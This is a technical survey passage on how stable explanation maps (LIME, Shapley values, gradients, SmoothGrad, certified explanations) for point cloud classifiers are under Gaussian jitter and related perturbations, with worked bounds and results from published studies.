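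Mathematical guarantees are of little practical help here. *GLIME* (2023) gives a number of patterns sufficient for LIME's coefficients to come close to their limit, but it contains the factor 2^(4C), where C is the number of clusters. For 32 clusters, this factor is about 3 × 10³⁸. Garreau and Mardaoui's bound grows more slowly, with the seventh power of C, but is still far above the numbers people use in practice.

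Direct measurements on images support the trend in the table. Telnoff and colleagues ran LIME repeatedly on the same documents and computed the rank correlation between runs. The correlation was 0.975 for a grid of 16 regions and 0.615 for the finest division they tried. However, the 16-region grid was less faithful than the text blocks, which had a correlation of 0.933. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten runs on each of 100 photographs with fixed regions. Standard LIME scored 0.889 out of 1 for agreement on the ranks of the top ten regions.

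Better sampling can reduce variation between reruns without extra network runs. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) proposes drawing patterns in pairs, with the second keeping exactly the clusters that the first removes. Effects that depend on two clusters being both present or both absent are the same in both members of a pair, so they cancel when the fit compares the two patterns. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing helps Kernel SHAP and shows a clear improvement in an example with 256 samples. Fixing the software's random seed makes every rerun identical, but the map keeps whatever error its one set of patterns produced.

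## Published tests of how explanations change with the input

No one appears to have published the most direct experiment, which would add Gaussian noise at several sigmas to many point clouds, run several explainers on each, and record how much the maps change while the predicted class stays the same. Existing tests either add noise without scoring stability, or score the response to a different change, such as rotation or extra points. The relevance of these results to jitter varies widely.

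### Gaussian noise across a whole test set

Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to plain jitter, in *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training*. They computed explanation maps for the 2,468 test clouds of ModelNet40, and for the same objects in ModelNet40-C with Gaussian noise at the highest of five severities. They did this for two versions of PointNet++, one with standard training on unaltered clouds and one trained on clouds with changes similar to those in the test, which they call adversarial training.

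Their maps consist of Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. Imagine building up a cloud from nothing by adding its pieces one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of a piece is the average rise in the network's output when that piece arrives, taken over all possible orders:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here n is the number of pieces, v(S) is the output when only the pieces in S are present, and the sum runs over all sets S that leave out piece i. The pieces' values add up to the output for the full cloud minus the output for the empty one. Tian and colleagues treat each point as a piece and use the probability of the true class as the output. Their pseudocode loops over every possible set, which no computer could do for 1,024 points, so the published values must be estimates that vary somewhat from run to run.

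The values in each cloud were sorted from highest to lowest, then averaged across all clouds at each rank. The resulting curve has a peak of a few very high values with standard training but not with adversarial training, so the adversarially trained network relies more evenly on the points.

Sorting removes the link between scores and points, which a stability test needs. If noise moved the ten highest scores from an airplane's tail to its nose, the curve would stay the same. Tian and colleagues sorted the scores because point clouds have no fixed order, so an airplane can't be compared with a chair point by point. But an airplane can be compared this way with its own jittered copy.

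The maps always explain the true class, so the curves also include clouds that the network misclassifies. When the network's confidence in the true class falls, there is less attribution to distribute among the points, which lowers the curve even if the pattern of the map is unchanged. Tian and colleagues do not give the sigma either. Their result is therefore good evidence about how concentrated the scores are and how training changes that, but it does not show whether the same points keep their scores.

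The concentrated scores motivated a training method called desensitising. The method uses an ordinarily trained network to compute Shapley values for the training clouds, then removes the points with the highest values. (The pseudocode as written keeps those points and removes the others, presumably by mistake.) The method then distorts the remaining points with a random matrix, adds random noise, and trains a network on the result. The final version also trains the network to give similar predictions for the clean and altered clouds.

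This method made PointNet++ more accurate under Gaussian noise, but mostly because it added distortion and noise during training, which has little to do with the Shapley values. Averaged over the five severities, accuracy was 85.61 percent with standard training, 86.37 percent with only the removal of high-scoring points added, 91.15 percent with only distortion and noise added, and 91.06 percent with both. Removing the points helped much more on simulated laser scans, where it raised accuracy from 31.78 to 42.05 percent. This makes sense because such scans lack parts of the object, while jitter leaves every part roughly in place.

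Tian and colleagues do not compare explanation maps before and after desensitising training. The method might well make maps more stable, because a network that relies on many points gives each one less credit, so moving one point should change the map less. The accuracy figures only weakly support this, because almost all of the accuracy gain under Gaussian noise also appears without the desensitising step.

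### Noise on one airplane

Mulawade and colleagues compared maps of a clean and a noisy cloud. Their explainer uses a segmentation network to help score object parts, such as wings and engines. On an airplane with "5% noise", the part scores were similar to those for the clean airplane, and they saw only minute variations up to 10 percent. At higher levels, the segmentation network mislabelled the parts, which made the maps wrong.

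The type of noise and the meaning of the percentage are both undefined, and the possible meanings imply very different amounts of noise. If the noise is Gaussian and 5 percent refers to the radius of a unit sphere, sigma is 0.05, which is nearly the full gap between neighbouring points in a cloud of 1,024. Similar explanation maps would then be an impressive result. If 5 percent refers to the gap between points, sigma is only about 0.003, and similar maps would be expected. The percentage could also be the share of points that move, in which case the noise would be impulse noise rather than jitter.

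The evidence is a visual comparison of maps for one airplane at the 5 percent noise level, with no stability score. Objects in this dataset also have only two to six parts, which limits how much their maps can change. With four parts, shuffling the scores at random leaves the same part on top a quarter of the time, compared with about 3 percent for 32 clusters. Credit can also shift between points within a wing without changing the map.

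The maps fail above 10 percent noise, evidently because the network that labels the parts fails before the classifier does. For the clean airplane, Mulawade and colleagues also made a map from the dataset's own part labels, and it looked much like the map from the predicted parts. A tester could apply the dataset's labels to the noisy copies too. If the maps then stayed similar above 10 percent, the classifier would still be relying on the same parts, and only the labelling would need fixing.

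### Small changes of local shape

The closest measure to a stability score for jitter comes from a study of several other changes, *Interpreting Representation Quality of DNNs for 3D Point Cloud Processing* (2021). Shen, Ren and colleagues divided each cloud of 1,024 points into 32 regions and computed a Shapley value for every region, using log(p / (1 − p)) as the output v, where p is the probability of the true class. They removed a region by moving its points to the centre of the cloud, because some of the networks need a minimum number of points.

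They then altered the cloud in many ways, recomputed the Shapley values each time, and recorded the range of each region's score:

aᵢ = ( max φ(i) − min φ(i) ) / Z

The maximum and minimum are taken over all the altered versions. Z is the sum of the absolute scores of all regions, averaged over the versions. The sensitivity of a network is the average of aᵢ over all regions and clouds. Dividing by Z makes the absolute scores add up to about 1, so the average absolute score of a region is about 1/32, or 0.031. A sensitivity of 0.031 therefore means that a typical region's score varies over a range as large as the average absolute score.

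Three of their tests change the local shape of the regions. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ are the variances of a region's points along its three main directions, then

linearity = (λ₁ − λ₂) / λ₁, planarity = (λ₂ − λ₃) / λ₁, scattering = λ₃ / λ₁

A region with high linearity looks like an edge, one with high planarity like a flat surface, and one with high scattering like a solid lump. Shen and colleagues moved the points in small steps that raised or lowered one of these quantities in all regions at once. No point could move more than 0.03, and none of the three variances could change by more than 0.003.

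The table gives the results on ModelNet10, a ten-class dataset related to ModelNet40. The fixed-graph network is a DGCNN that keeps the same links between neighbouring points at every layer. Its adversarially trained version learned from rotations and shifts chosen to cause errors.

| Network | Rotation | Shift | Scaling | Linearity | Planarity | Scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.159 | 0.110 | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
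| PointNet++ | 0.171 | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| DGCNN | 0.174 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Fixed-graph network | 0.174 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Fixed-graph network, adversarially trained | 0.034 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.029 |

When the local shape changed, a typical region's score in PointNet varied over a range equal to about a quarter of the average score. In DGCNN, the range was between half and three quarters of the average. Shen and colleagues attribute PointNet's low variation to its lack of local operations, which Ren and colleagues also used to explain its better accuracy under jitter.

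The networks that lost more accuracy under the jitter of ModelNet-C also have higher scattering sensitivities. PointNet lost 11 percentage points and has a sensitivity of 0.009, DGCNN lost 24 points and has a sensitivity of 0.023, and PointNet++ lost 30 points and has a sensitivity of 0.029. Three networks are too few to establish a rule, and on a second dataset DGCNN and PointNet++ tie at 0.016, while PointNet is again lowest at 0.005.

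Scattering is the quantity most like jitter, because noise perpendicular to a surface makes the surface thicker. Jitter adds about σ² to each of a region's three variances. At σ = 0.02 this is 0.0004, well within the test's limit of 0.003. The movements in the test are also similar in size to those from jitter, which moves points by 0.03 on average at σ = 0.019. In these respects, the test covers changes at least as large as those from moderate jitter.

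However, Shen and colleagues moved the points of a region in a coordinated way, whereas jitter moves each point independently. Smoothly flattening the tail fin hardly changes which points are neighbours, but independent noise does, and DGCNN's links depend on these neighbours. The sensitivities are also ranges between extremes found by a directed search, so they could overstate the effect of a typical random draw. It isn't clear which difference matters more. The ranking of the networks probably holds for jitter too, but the sensitivity values do not.

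Sampling error could inflate these ranges, because Shen and colleagues estimate the Shapley values from random sets of regions. Another of their networks, PointConv, uses only the relative positions of points, so shifting the whole cloud should not change its scores. Its measured sensitivity to shifts was 0.0002, so sampling error added very little to the figures in the table, provided they used the same sampling procedure throughout.

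### Rotation

Every network in the table with ordinary training is far more sensitive to rotation than to changes in local shape. Shen and colleagues rotated each cloud by up to 45 degrees about each of the three axes. For DGCNN, the range of 0.174 is more than five times the average score, which is enough to make a leading region irrelevant. Some of this change comes with a wrong prediction, because the test includes clouds that the network misclassifies after rotation.

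The maps may still be stable under jitter despite these large values. A 45-degree turn about a single axis moves a point on the surface of the unit sphere by up to 0.77, nearly fifty times the average movement at sigma 0.01. The turn also leaves the distances between points unchanged. A network can therefore fail badly under rotation because it learned where an airplane's nose usually points, while jitter doesn't change the nose's direction.

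Regions with high scores tended to vary the most. The correlation between a region's average score and its sensitivity to rotation was 0.65 for PointNet, 0.79 for DGCNN and 0.83 for the fixed-graph network. The most sensitive regions usually lay on edges and corners. The correlation is a problem for anyone who reads only the highest scores on a map, but part of it comes from the size of the scores. If every score rose or fell by 20 percent, the highest scores would change the most in absolute terms, but the ranking would stay the same. Shen and colleagues do not report the correlation with relative change, which would separate the two effects, or the correlation for changes of local shape, which would be more useful for jitter.

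Adversarial training reduced the fixed-graph network's sensitivity to rotation from 0.174 to 0.034, but raised its sensitivity to scattering from 0.023 to 0.029, and from 0.016 to 0.028 on the second dataset. Shen and colleagues interpret this as a shift of attention from orientation and position to structure, which seems reasonable. Training against one kind of change can therefore make maps less stable under another, so a network with steady maps under rotation may have less stable maps under jitter than an ordinary network.

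Results for the same network show that smoothness across a shape and stability are different properties. Shen and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the average difference between the scores of neighbouring regions from 0.083 to 0.029 over the rotated clouds. The maps thus became smoother but also more sensitive to local shape.

Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on ModelNet10 from 95.1 to 91.0 percent. On the second dataset, the adversarially trained network confidently classified an empty cloud, with all points at the centre, as a knife. This happened again in each of five training runs with different starting weights. Shapley values add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the full and the empty cloud, so the values for the regions of a real knife add up to almost zero. Shen and colleagues left knives out of one of their smoothness comparisons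 for this reason.

Ordinary data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies) had a similar but weaker effect. Training with rotations about a random axis lowered the sensitivity to rotation from 0.155 to 0.057 for PointNet and from 0.173 to 0.052 for DGCNN. Training with adversarial rotations lowered it to 0.036 for DGCNN. Training with random shifts or scaling also reduced sensitivity to the change used in training. The comparison did not include jitter, but these results suggest that training with jitter would make maps more stable under jitter.

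Levi and Gilboa measured how rotation affects FBI, their explainer that adds up each point's features before pooling. For each point, they divided the change in score by the original score, then averaged the results over points, shapes and several severities of rotation.

| Network | Accuracy under rotation | Average change in FBI |
|---|---|---|
| LGR-Net, designed for rotation invariance | 91.1% | 1% |
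| GDANet | 78.8% | 52% |
| DGCNN | 78.5% | 174% |
| RPC | 76.8% | 215% |
| PointNet | 59.1% | 2,873% |

The networks are in the same order in both columns, so maps changed least in the networks that coped best with rotation. The sizes of the changes are harder to interpret, because dividing by the original score gives enormous weight to points whose scores were close to zero, and an overall rise in feature values also counts as a change. If every score in PointNet grew thirtyfold, the result would be 2,900 percent, even though the map would have the same pattern.

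Shen and colleagues tested the same two networks and found PointNet slightly less sensitive to rotation than DGCNN (0.159 against 0.174), whereas the change in FBI is more than sixteen times as large for PointNet as for DGCNN. The explainers and rotations differ, but the scaling of the scores probably contributes much to this discrepancy. Shen and colleagues divide the range of every region in a cloud by the same total, so regions with scores near zero cannot dominate the result. A jitter test with FBI should therefore normalise the maps and also report a rank-based measure.

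Both papers found almost constant scores in networks built for rotation invariance. Shen and colleagues measured 0.002 for a rotation-invariant version of PointNet++ and 0.010 for one of DGCNN. A network can achieve this by using quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as distances between points. No equivalent solution exists for jitter, because it changes every distance.

### Extra points

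Ahmadi and colleagues tested the stability of LIME and SMILE explanations by inserting a ball of 30 points at random places on one airplane. They used each explainer to find the most important clusters. Over ten altered copies, the mean Jaccard index with the original map was 0.78 for both explainers. The paper describes the ball as noise and the score as a benchmark for the stability of point cloud explanations, but the score does not measure stability under added Gaussian noise.

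They do not state how many clusters they compared. If they compared the six clusters that their maps highlight, typically at most one of them changed. For example, the mean is 0.78 if three copies keep all six clusters, six lose one, and one loses two. A mean of 0.78 is high agreement, since random sets average about 0.11.

Some of the disagreement comes from the design of the test. When the ball forms its own cluster and that cluster enters the top six, it replaces another, so the index can't exceed 0.71 even if nothing else in the map has changed. Ahmadi and colleagues saw noticeable shifts when the ball ranked as the most important feature, which they think happens when it lies near a crucial part of the airplane. If the network does rely on the ball in those cases, a faithful map should highlight it, and the lower score doesn't indicate a flaw in the explainer.

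The paper gives no index for repeated runs on the unaltered airplane, so the contribution of rerun variation is unknown. It was probably small, since the airplane's map stayed the same with at least 750 removal patterns. One airplane and ten copies are too few to show how other objects would behave.

Adding a ball of points leaves all 1,024 original points in place, while jitter moves every one of them. In a PointNet without alignment steps, the added points can only raise the pooled maxima, and any feature whose maximum they don't exceed keeps its old value. Jitter changes almost every pooled value slightly, raising some and lowering others. The index for jitter could therefore be higher or lower than the ball's 0.78, and neither can be converted into the other.

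Scattered stray points have a much stronger effect on some maps. Levi and Gilboa applied FBI to clouds from ModelNet-C with 10 to 50 outliers in the space around the object. In DGCNN, GDANet and RPC, the outliers had larger features than the points of the object and so received high scores. This surprised them, because in image classification, unfamiliar inputs tend to produce smaller features. They also computed the outliers' share of the total score:

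R = (sum of FBI over the outliers) / (sum of FBI over all points)

The larger this share, the lower the network's accuracy, which was 74.31 percent for GDANet, 72.55 for RPC and 70.50 for DGCNN. Levi and Gilboa describe the relationship as linear, but three networks with accuracies within four percentage points of each other are weak evidence for that.

Gradient-based scores behave similarly. *PointCVaR* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses them to clean up clouds before classification. The method takes the gradient with respect to each point's coordinates and its features at several layers, normalises each layer, and averages the results. In a clean cloud, most points score low and a few score high. Adding outliers raises the high end of this distribution. The method deletes the highest-scoring points, for instance the top 5 percent, and classifies the rest.

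Outliers score high partly because of how this method computes the scores. Li and colleagues differentiate the classification loss plus a term that measures how unevenly spaced the points are, and an isolated point strongly affects that term whatever the classifier does. Still, the success of the cleaning step fits the finding about FBI. A map of a raw scan may mostly show where the stray points are, which can correctly describe what the network responded to.

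Whether this applies to jitter depends on sigma. Among 1,024 jittered points, the largest displacement is typically about four times sigma. At sigma 0.01 that is 0.04, less than the gap between neighbours, so no point becomes a true outlier. At 0.05 it is 0.2, or nearly four gaps, and a few points may end up well off the surface. Explanation maps could therefore start to highlight stray points at the top of the usual noise range, which they would not do at low noise. A test with only one sigma would not show this change.

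### Pooling and the spread of scores

The strongest reason to expect unstable gradient maps is max pooling, which gives all the credit for a feature to one point. Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, replaced the max pooling in PointNet with three alternatives and examined how integrated gradients distributed the scores. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth:

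G = Σᵢ Σⱼ | |aᵢ| − |aⱼ| | / (2n² · ā)

Here aᵢ is the score of point i, n is the number of points, and ā is the mean of the absolute scores. G is 0 when all points have scores of the same size and approaches 1 when only one point has a nonzero score.

They also attacked each network by moving only the highest-scoring point until the predicted class changed. With max pooling, this point had to move about 0.85 on average, which is most of the sphere's radius and much farther than jitter would move it.

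| Pooling | Accuracy on ModelNet40 | Gini coefficient | Points with a positive score | Success of the one-point attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 87.1% | 0.91 | 397 | 98.7% |
| Average | 83.8% | 0.53 | 719 | 44.8% |
| Sum | 76.7% | 0.49 | 868 | 16.7% |
| Median | 74.5% | 0.57 | 548 | 0.9% |

Max pooling produced by far the most concentrated scores. With average pooling, nearly twice as many points had a positive score, but accuracy was 3.3 percentage points lower. Tan and Kotthaus suggest that spreading the scores over more points makes a network more robust to damage at any single point. Some of the differences in the table must be due to training, however. For a fixed number of points, the sum is a multiple of the average, so the networks with sum and average pooling could in principle compute the same functions, but their accuracies differ by seven percentage points.

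These maps all explain clean clouds, so the comparison shows how concentrated the scores are, not how they change with the input. A more even map may not be more stable, although the results of Tian and colleagues might suggest that it is. Median pooling was almost immune to the one-point attack, and its Gini coefficient is close to that of average pooling. But it still credits each feature to whichever point has the middle value, and many other points usually have values close to it, so a little noise could change which point gets the credit.

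In the earlier example of a feature equal to a point's height on a sphere, the highest of 1,024 points remained the highest in about 27 percent of draws at sigma 0.01. Near the middle, neighbouring values are about 0.002 apart, a fifth of sigma, and I roughly calculate that the middle point would remain the middle point in about 7 percent of draws. The pooled value would barely move, which explains why the network's prediction can be robust even though the point credited for it keeps changing.

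With average pooling, every point contributes to every feature in the same proportion before and after the noise, so a gradient can jump only where a ReLU switches on or off. Average pooling is therefore a better candidate for stable gradient maps than either pooling method that selects a single point. Tan and Kotthaus did not add jitter to any of the four networks they trained, but testing them this way would require little more than noisy copies of the clouds.

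## Averaging over noise and guarantees of stability

Changing the pooling step means training a new network. For a network that already exists, an explainer can soften the jumps by computing the map on many noisy copies of the cloud and averaging the results. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced this method for images in *SmoothGrad*. With n copies, the averaged map is

ā(x) = (1/n) Σₖ a(x + uₖ), with each coordinate of uₖ an independent draw from N(0, τ²)

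The explainer adds this smoothing noise on purpose. It is separate from the jitter of standard deviation σ that the cloud may already contain.

### How averaging shares the credit

In the two-point example, point A leads point B by only 0.02 on one feature, yet a plain gradient map gives A all the credit for that feature. SmoothGrad with tau 0.01 gives A 0.76 and B 0.24, which are the shares of noisy copies in which each point leads. The table shows what happens when jitter swaps the two feature values and B leads by 0.02.

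| Smoothing noise tau | Scores of A and B before jitter | Scores of A and B after jitter | Change in A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.92 and 0.08 | 0.08 and 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.76 and 0.24 | 0.24 and 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 0.02 | 0.64 and 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 and 0.44 | 0.44 and 0.56 | 0.11 |

More smoothing noise makes the scores steadier but less informative, and at tau 0.05 the map hardly distinguishes A from B. Averaging doesn't make the ranking more stable, because whichever point has the larger value still gets the higher score. At sigma 0.01 the order reverses in the same 24 percent of draws as before. As with FBI, only a distance between maps would show that the scores are steadier.

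These scores assume an exact average. With 50 copies, A's score of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.06. Halving that error takes 200 copies, because it falls with the square root of n. The computation grows in proportion to n. Levi and Gilboa timed one gradient map at 6 milliseconds for PointNet and 8 for DGCNN, so 50 copies need less than half a second, still far less than LIME takes. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their image maps beyond 50 copies, and *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) still uses 50.

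Averaging over random copies also makes a deterministic explainer's output vary between runs. A tester can avoid this by using the same 50 noise draws for the clean and the jittered cloud. The averaged map still jumps whenever one copy crosses a boundary, but each jump moves only a fiftieth of the credit.

### What the averaged map explains

Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed network, whose output is the average class score over noisy copies of the input. An average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed network. For point clouds, the same choice arises when the explainer condenses a point's three rates into one score. If a point's gradient has the same length in every copy but points up in half of them and down in the other half, averaging the vectors first gives a score of zero, while averaging their lengths gives that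 length. Anyone reporting a SmoothGrad map should state which average it uses.

The signed version also connects the two main families of explainers. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad equals C-LIME, a variant of LIME that fits a linear model to the network's outputs on copies of the input with added Gaussian noise. The equality holds for the exact averages, so maps computed from a limited number of copies can still differ.

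One objection to averaging over noise is that it explains a point cloud's surroundings rather than the cloud the user asked about. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that averaging explanations over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness. The noisy clouds are also mostly unrealistic, since jitter moves points off the object's surface. *AdaptGrad* (2024) describes a related problem in images, where smoothing noise pushes some pixel values outside their valid range and these samples leave noise in the final map. Coordinates have no such range, but a network trained only on clean surfaces may respond strangely to rough ones.

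The noise level usually used for images would make this much worse. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range between the smallest and largest pixel value. For coordinates between −1 and 1, that means a tau of 0.2 to 0.4, or about four to seven times the gap between neighbouring points, which would destroy most of the airplane's shape.

Yeh and colleagues reply to the objection by showing that a map far more sensitive than the network's output must have high infidelity somewhere nearby, and that under certain assumptions averaging lowers both sensitivity and infidelity. In image tests, Kiourti and colleagues found SmoothGrad to be very stable but the least faithful method, which suggests that these assumptions do not always hold in practice.

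Averaging can be defended for PointNet because its usual training includes jitter of 0.02. Copies made with a tau of up to 0.02 resemble the training data, so the average describes the network on inputs it has learned to handle. This defence is weaker for a network such as Point-MAE, whose accuracy drops sharply even at a sigma of 0.01. The network assigns some noisy copies to a different class, and their gradients explain a score that no longer decides the prediction. The share of copies that keep the class is therefore worth reporting with the map.

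The original evidence for SmoothGrad is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found its maps more coherent than those from plain or integrated gradients, which is evidence of smoothness within a map, not of stability under noise. In a smaller demonstration, closer to a jitter test, they moved one image in a straight line towards a copy with Gaussian noise of 0.01. The two images looked the same and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient at one pixel fluctuated strongly.

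The nearest test in three dimensions is on voxels, the small cubes that make up a 3D scan. *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (2024) found SmoothGrad more faithful and less sensitive than integrated gradients, though the differences were smaller than the spread of the results. *3D Point Cloud Feature Explanations Using Gradient-Based Methods* (2020) applied gradient explainers to point clouds and noted that such maps are noisy. Levi and Gilboa did not include SmoothGrad in their comparison. Apparently nobody has published a test of whether SmoothGrad makes point cloud maps more stable under jitter.

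### The worst-case bound

Averaging comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that every score lies between 0 and 1, as in a critical-point map or a map that marks the top-k set with ones. Each exactly averaged score then has a Lipschitz constant of at most

√(2/π) / τ

no matter how abruptly the original map jumps. Gradient scores have no fixed upper limit, so they need rescaling in each copy before the bound applies.

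For τ = 0.02, the constant is about 40. Jitter with σ = 0.01 shifts a cloud of 1,024 points by a total length of about 0.55, so the bound allows a score to change by up to 22. This bound is useless here because a score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1. *Towards the Unification* has a tighter constant of 1/(2τ), or 25, and the best possible constant is 1/(τ√(2π)), or 20, but these still allow changes of 14 and 11.

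Increasing τ doesn't make the guarantee useful. For 1,024 points, the permitted change is about 44 times σ/τ, which falls below 1 only when τ exceeds 0.44. Even with the best constant, τ must exceed 0.22, which is four times the point spacing. The permitted change is larger for denser clouds, because the length of the jitter grows with the square root of the number of points.

The average change under random noise can still be small, because the bound assumes that the whole shift, of length 0.55, is in the direction that changes the score fastest. Jitter spreads the shift over 3,072 directions and moves the cloud by only about 0.01 in any one of them. A standard inequality for Gaussian variables shows that a score with Lipschitz constant L has a standard deviation of at most Lσ across jittered copies. This limit is 0.4 with the first constant and 0.2 with the best one, whatever the number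 of points. In the two-point example, averaging with tau 0.02 reduces the standard deviation of A's score from 0.43 to 0.17.

This limit applies to how much the jittered copies' scores differ from one another. Their mean may also differ from the clean cloud's score, because jitter and smoothing noise combine to a total of √(0.02² + 0.01²), or about 0.022. In the two-point example, this shifts A's mean score only from 0.64 to 0.62. The shift could be much larger if a score depends on the cloud's overall roughness, because every noisy copy differs from the clean cloud in roughness.

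### Certified explanations

A certificate is a guarantee for one input. Many certificates for explanations build on randomized smoothing, for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight guarantee. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with a smoothed version that returns the most common prediction over noisy copies of the input. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, no change to the input below a certain total length can alter the result.

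Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) applied this to individual pixels in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method computes the map for 100 noisy copies of an image and marks the top K percent of pixels in each map. It certifies a pixel as important if the pixel belongs to the top set with a probability above a threshold q, and as unimportant if it stays outside with the same probability. Otherwise it abstains. The certified labels then hold for every change to the image shorter than

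R = τ · Φ⁻¹(q)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With their settings of tau 0.15 and q = 0.75, R is 0.10. The guarantee covers targeted changes as well as random ones, but it applies to the smoothed labels and not to the map from a single run.

Among 12 explainers for image classifiers, most gradient-based methods had almost no certified pixels at the input layer. RISE, which averages over random masks, had the most certified pixels there. At the last layer, plain gradients had high certification rates because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every input. They located objects no better than chance.

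For a cloud of 1,024 points, a radius of 0.10 covers jitter only up to a sigma of 0.0018, and a tau of 0.15 would be nearly three times the point spacing. With a more reasonable tau of 0.02 and the same q, the certificate covers jitter only up to a sigma of 0.00024. The method's counting step is much more useful for jitter than the certificate, because the share of noisy copies in which a point stays in the top set directly measures its stability under Gaussian noise of standard deviation tau.

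*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) applied the underlying certificate to point clouds, though for part labels and not for explanations. It used a version of PointNet++ that assigns each of 2,048 points to an object part, such as a wing. The network was trained with noise of 0.25, the same level used for smoothing. Without a certificate, it labelled 81 percent of points correctly. The second and third columns below follow from the formula for R.

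| Threshold q | Certified length R | Jitter sigma of that length | Points without a label | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.002 | 32% | 62% |
| 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.003 | 44% | 52% |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.005 | 56% | 41% |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.007 | 78% | 20% |

Even the strictest setting does not reach a sigma of 0.01, and it leaves more than three quarters of the points unlabeled. The paper attributes this partly to points moving onto a different part of the object. Certificates for explanation maps would probably do no better, since scores depend on how points compete within the network as well as on their positions.

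*Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* certifies a whole map at once. It averages the map over noise drawn uniformly from a ball around the input and gives a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the averaged maps of two inputs. The bound depends on how much the two balls overlap. In 3,072 dimensions, jitter of sigma 0.01 moves the input by about 0.55. Balls with a radius of 1.11, the length of noise with tau 0.02, have almost no overlap when their centres are that far apart, so the jitter would also remove nearly all the overlap this guarantee depends on.

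Some recent guarantees concern a different property that is also called "stability". In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) keep the top 25 percent of an input's features, such as patches of an image, and hide the rest. They then reveal up to r more features at random and check whether the prediction stays the same. The stability rate is the probability that it does. In one of their examples, three extra patches change the prediction from a sea turtle to a coral reef. The explainer runs only once, on the unaltered input, so the rate shows whether the selected features are enough to support the prediction. It does not measure how the map responds to moved coordinates.

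An earlier method, in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), guarantees the prediction for every possible addition of up to r features. It needs a classifier that averages over random masks, and if each mask keeps a quarter of the features, the guarantee covers at most two additions. Jin and colleagues avoid this restriction by estimating a probability. To come within ε of the true rate with confidence 1 − δ, they need

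N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random samples, however many features the input has. Their tests used images and text. A version for point clouds could hide and reveal clusters, as surrogate explainers already do, but it would still not be a test of jitter.

The sample-size formula, however, holds for any yes-or-no outcome of independent draws. A tester could draw jittered copies of a cloud and record whether the top-6 set keeps a Jaccard index of at least 0.5. With 150 copies, the tester could estimate the probability that it does to within 10 percentage points with 90 percent confidence, and with 738 copies, to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. This guarantee holds regardless of the number of points in the cloud, but it applies only to random noise on one cloud at one sigma and doesn't cover targeted changes.

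### Smoother networks

Averaging smooths the explanation map without changing the network. A network with fewer abrupt changes would need less averaging. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise during training also made image maps cleaner, and that combining it with averaging helped more than either alone. PointNet's standard training may already provide part of this benefit.

A more direct change is to replace the operations that cause the jumps. The softplus function, ln(1 + e^(βt))/β, follows the ReLU closely but bends gradually at zero. Max pooling has a similar substitute:

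g = (1/β) · ln( Σⱼ e^(β·h(xⱼ)) )

The gradient of g divides the credit for a feature among the points in proportion to e^(β·h(xⱼ)). With β = 50, A and B in the two-point example receive 0.73 and 0.27 if h is far lower at the other points. These values are close to the result of SmoothGrad with tau = 0.01, and computing them takes a single pass.

In a large cloud, the division of credit depends heavily on β. Suppose the other 1,022 points have a value of 0.80. With β = 50 they receive 3 percent of the credit between them, but with β = 10 they receive about 99 percent and A receives less than 1 percent. The smooth maximum also exceeds the true one by up to ln(N)/β, or 0.14 for 1,024 points and β = 50. Using the smooth maximum in a trained PointNet therefore changes the pooled values, and the map explains a slightly different network unless someone retrains it.

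Training methods can make the class score smoother without adding components. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) argues that training which settles in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights matter less, also makes the output less curved as a function of the input, and that this makes gradient maps more robust. The paper is about adversarial changes to the input, so its results may not carry over to jitter. These methods also do not stop the neighbour lists in DGCNN from switching.

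### Classifiers with built-in point scores

Some classifiers produce point scores while they make the prediction, so they need no separate explainer. De Vries, Naidoo and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for such networks in *Interpretable point cloud classification using multiple instance learning*. They keep the part of a network that computes features for each point and replace the usual pooling. In the version called conjunctive pooling, one small network gives point i a weight aᵢ between 0 and 1, another gives it a class score ŷᵢ, and the output for the whole cloud is

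Ŷ = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢŷᵢ

As with ordinary average pooling, credit can't jump from one point to another at this step. The terms aᵢŷᵢ are part of the network's actual computation, which is a strong argument for their faithfulness. The displayed scores are one step removed from these terms, because De Vries and colleagues convert each point's scores into shares across the classes. Jumps can still occur earlier in the network, for instance where DGCNN recomputes the links between points.

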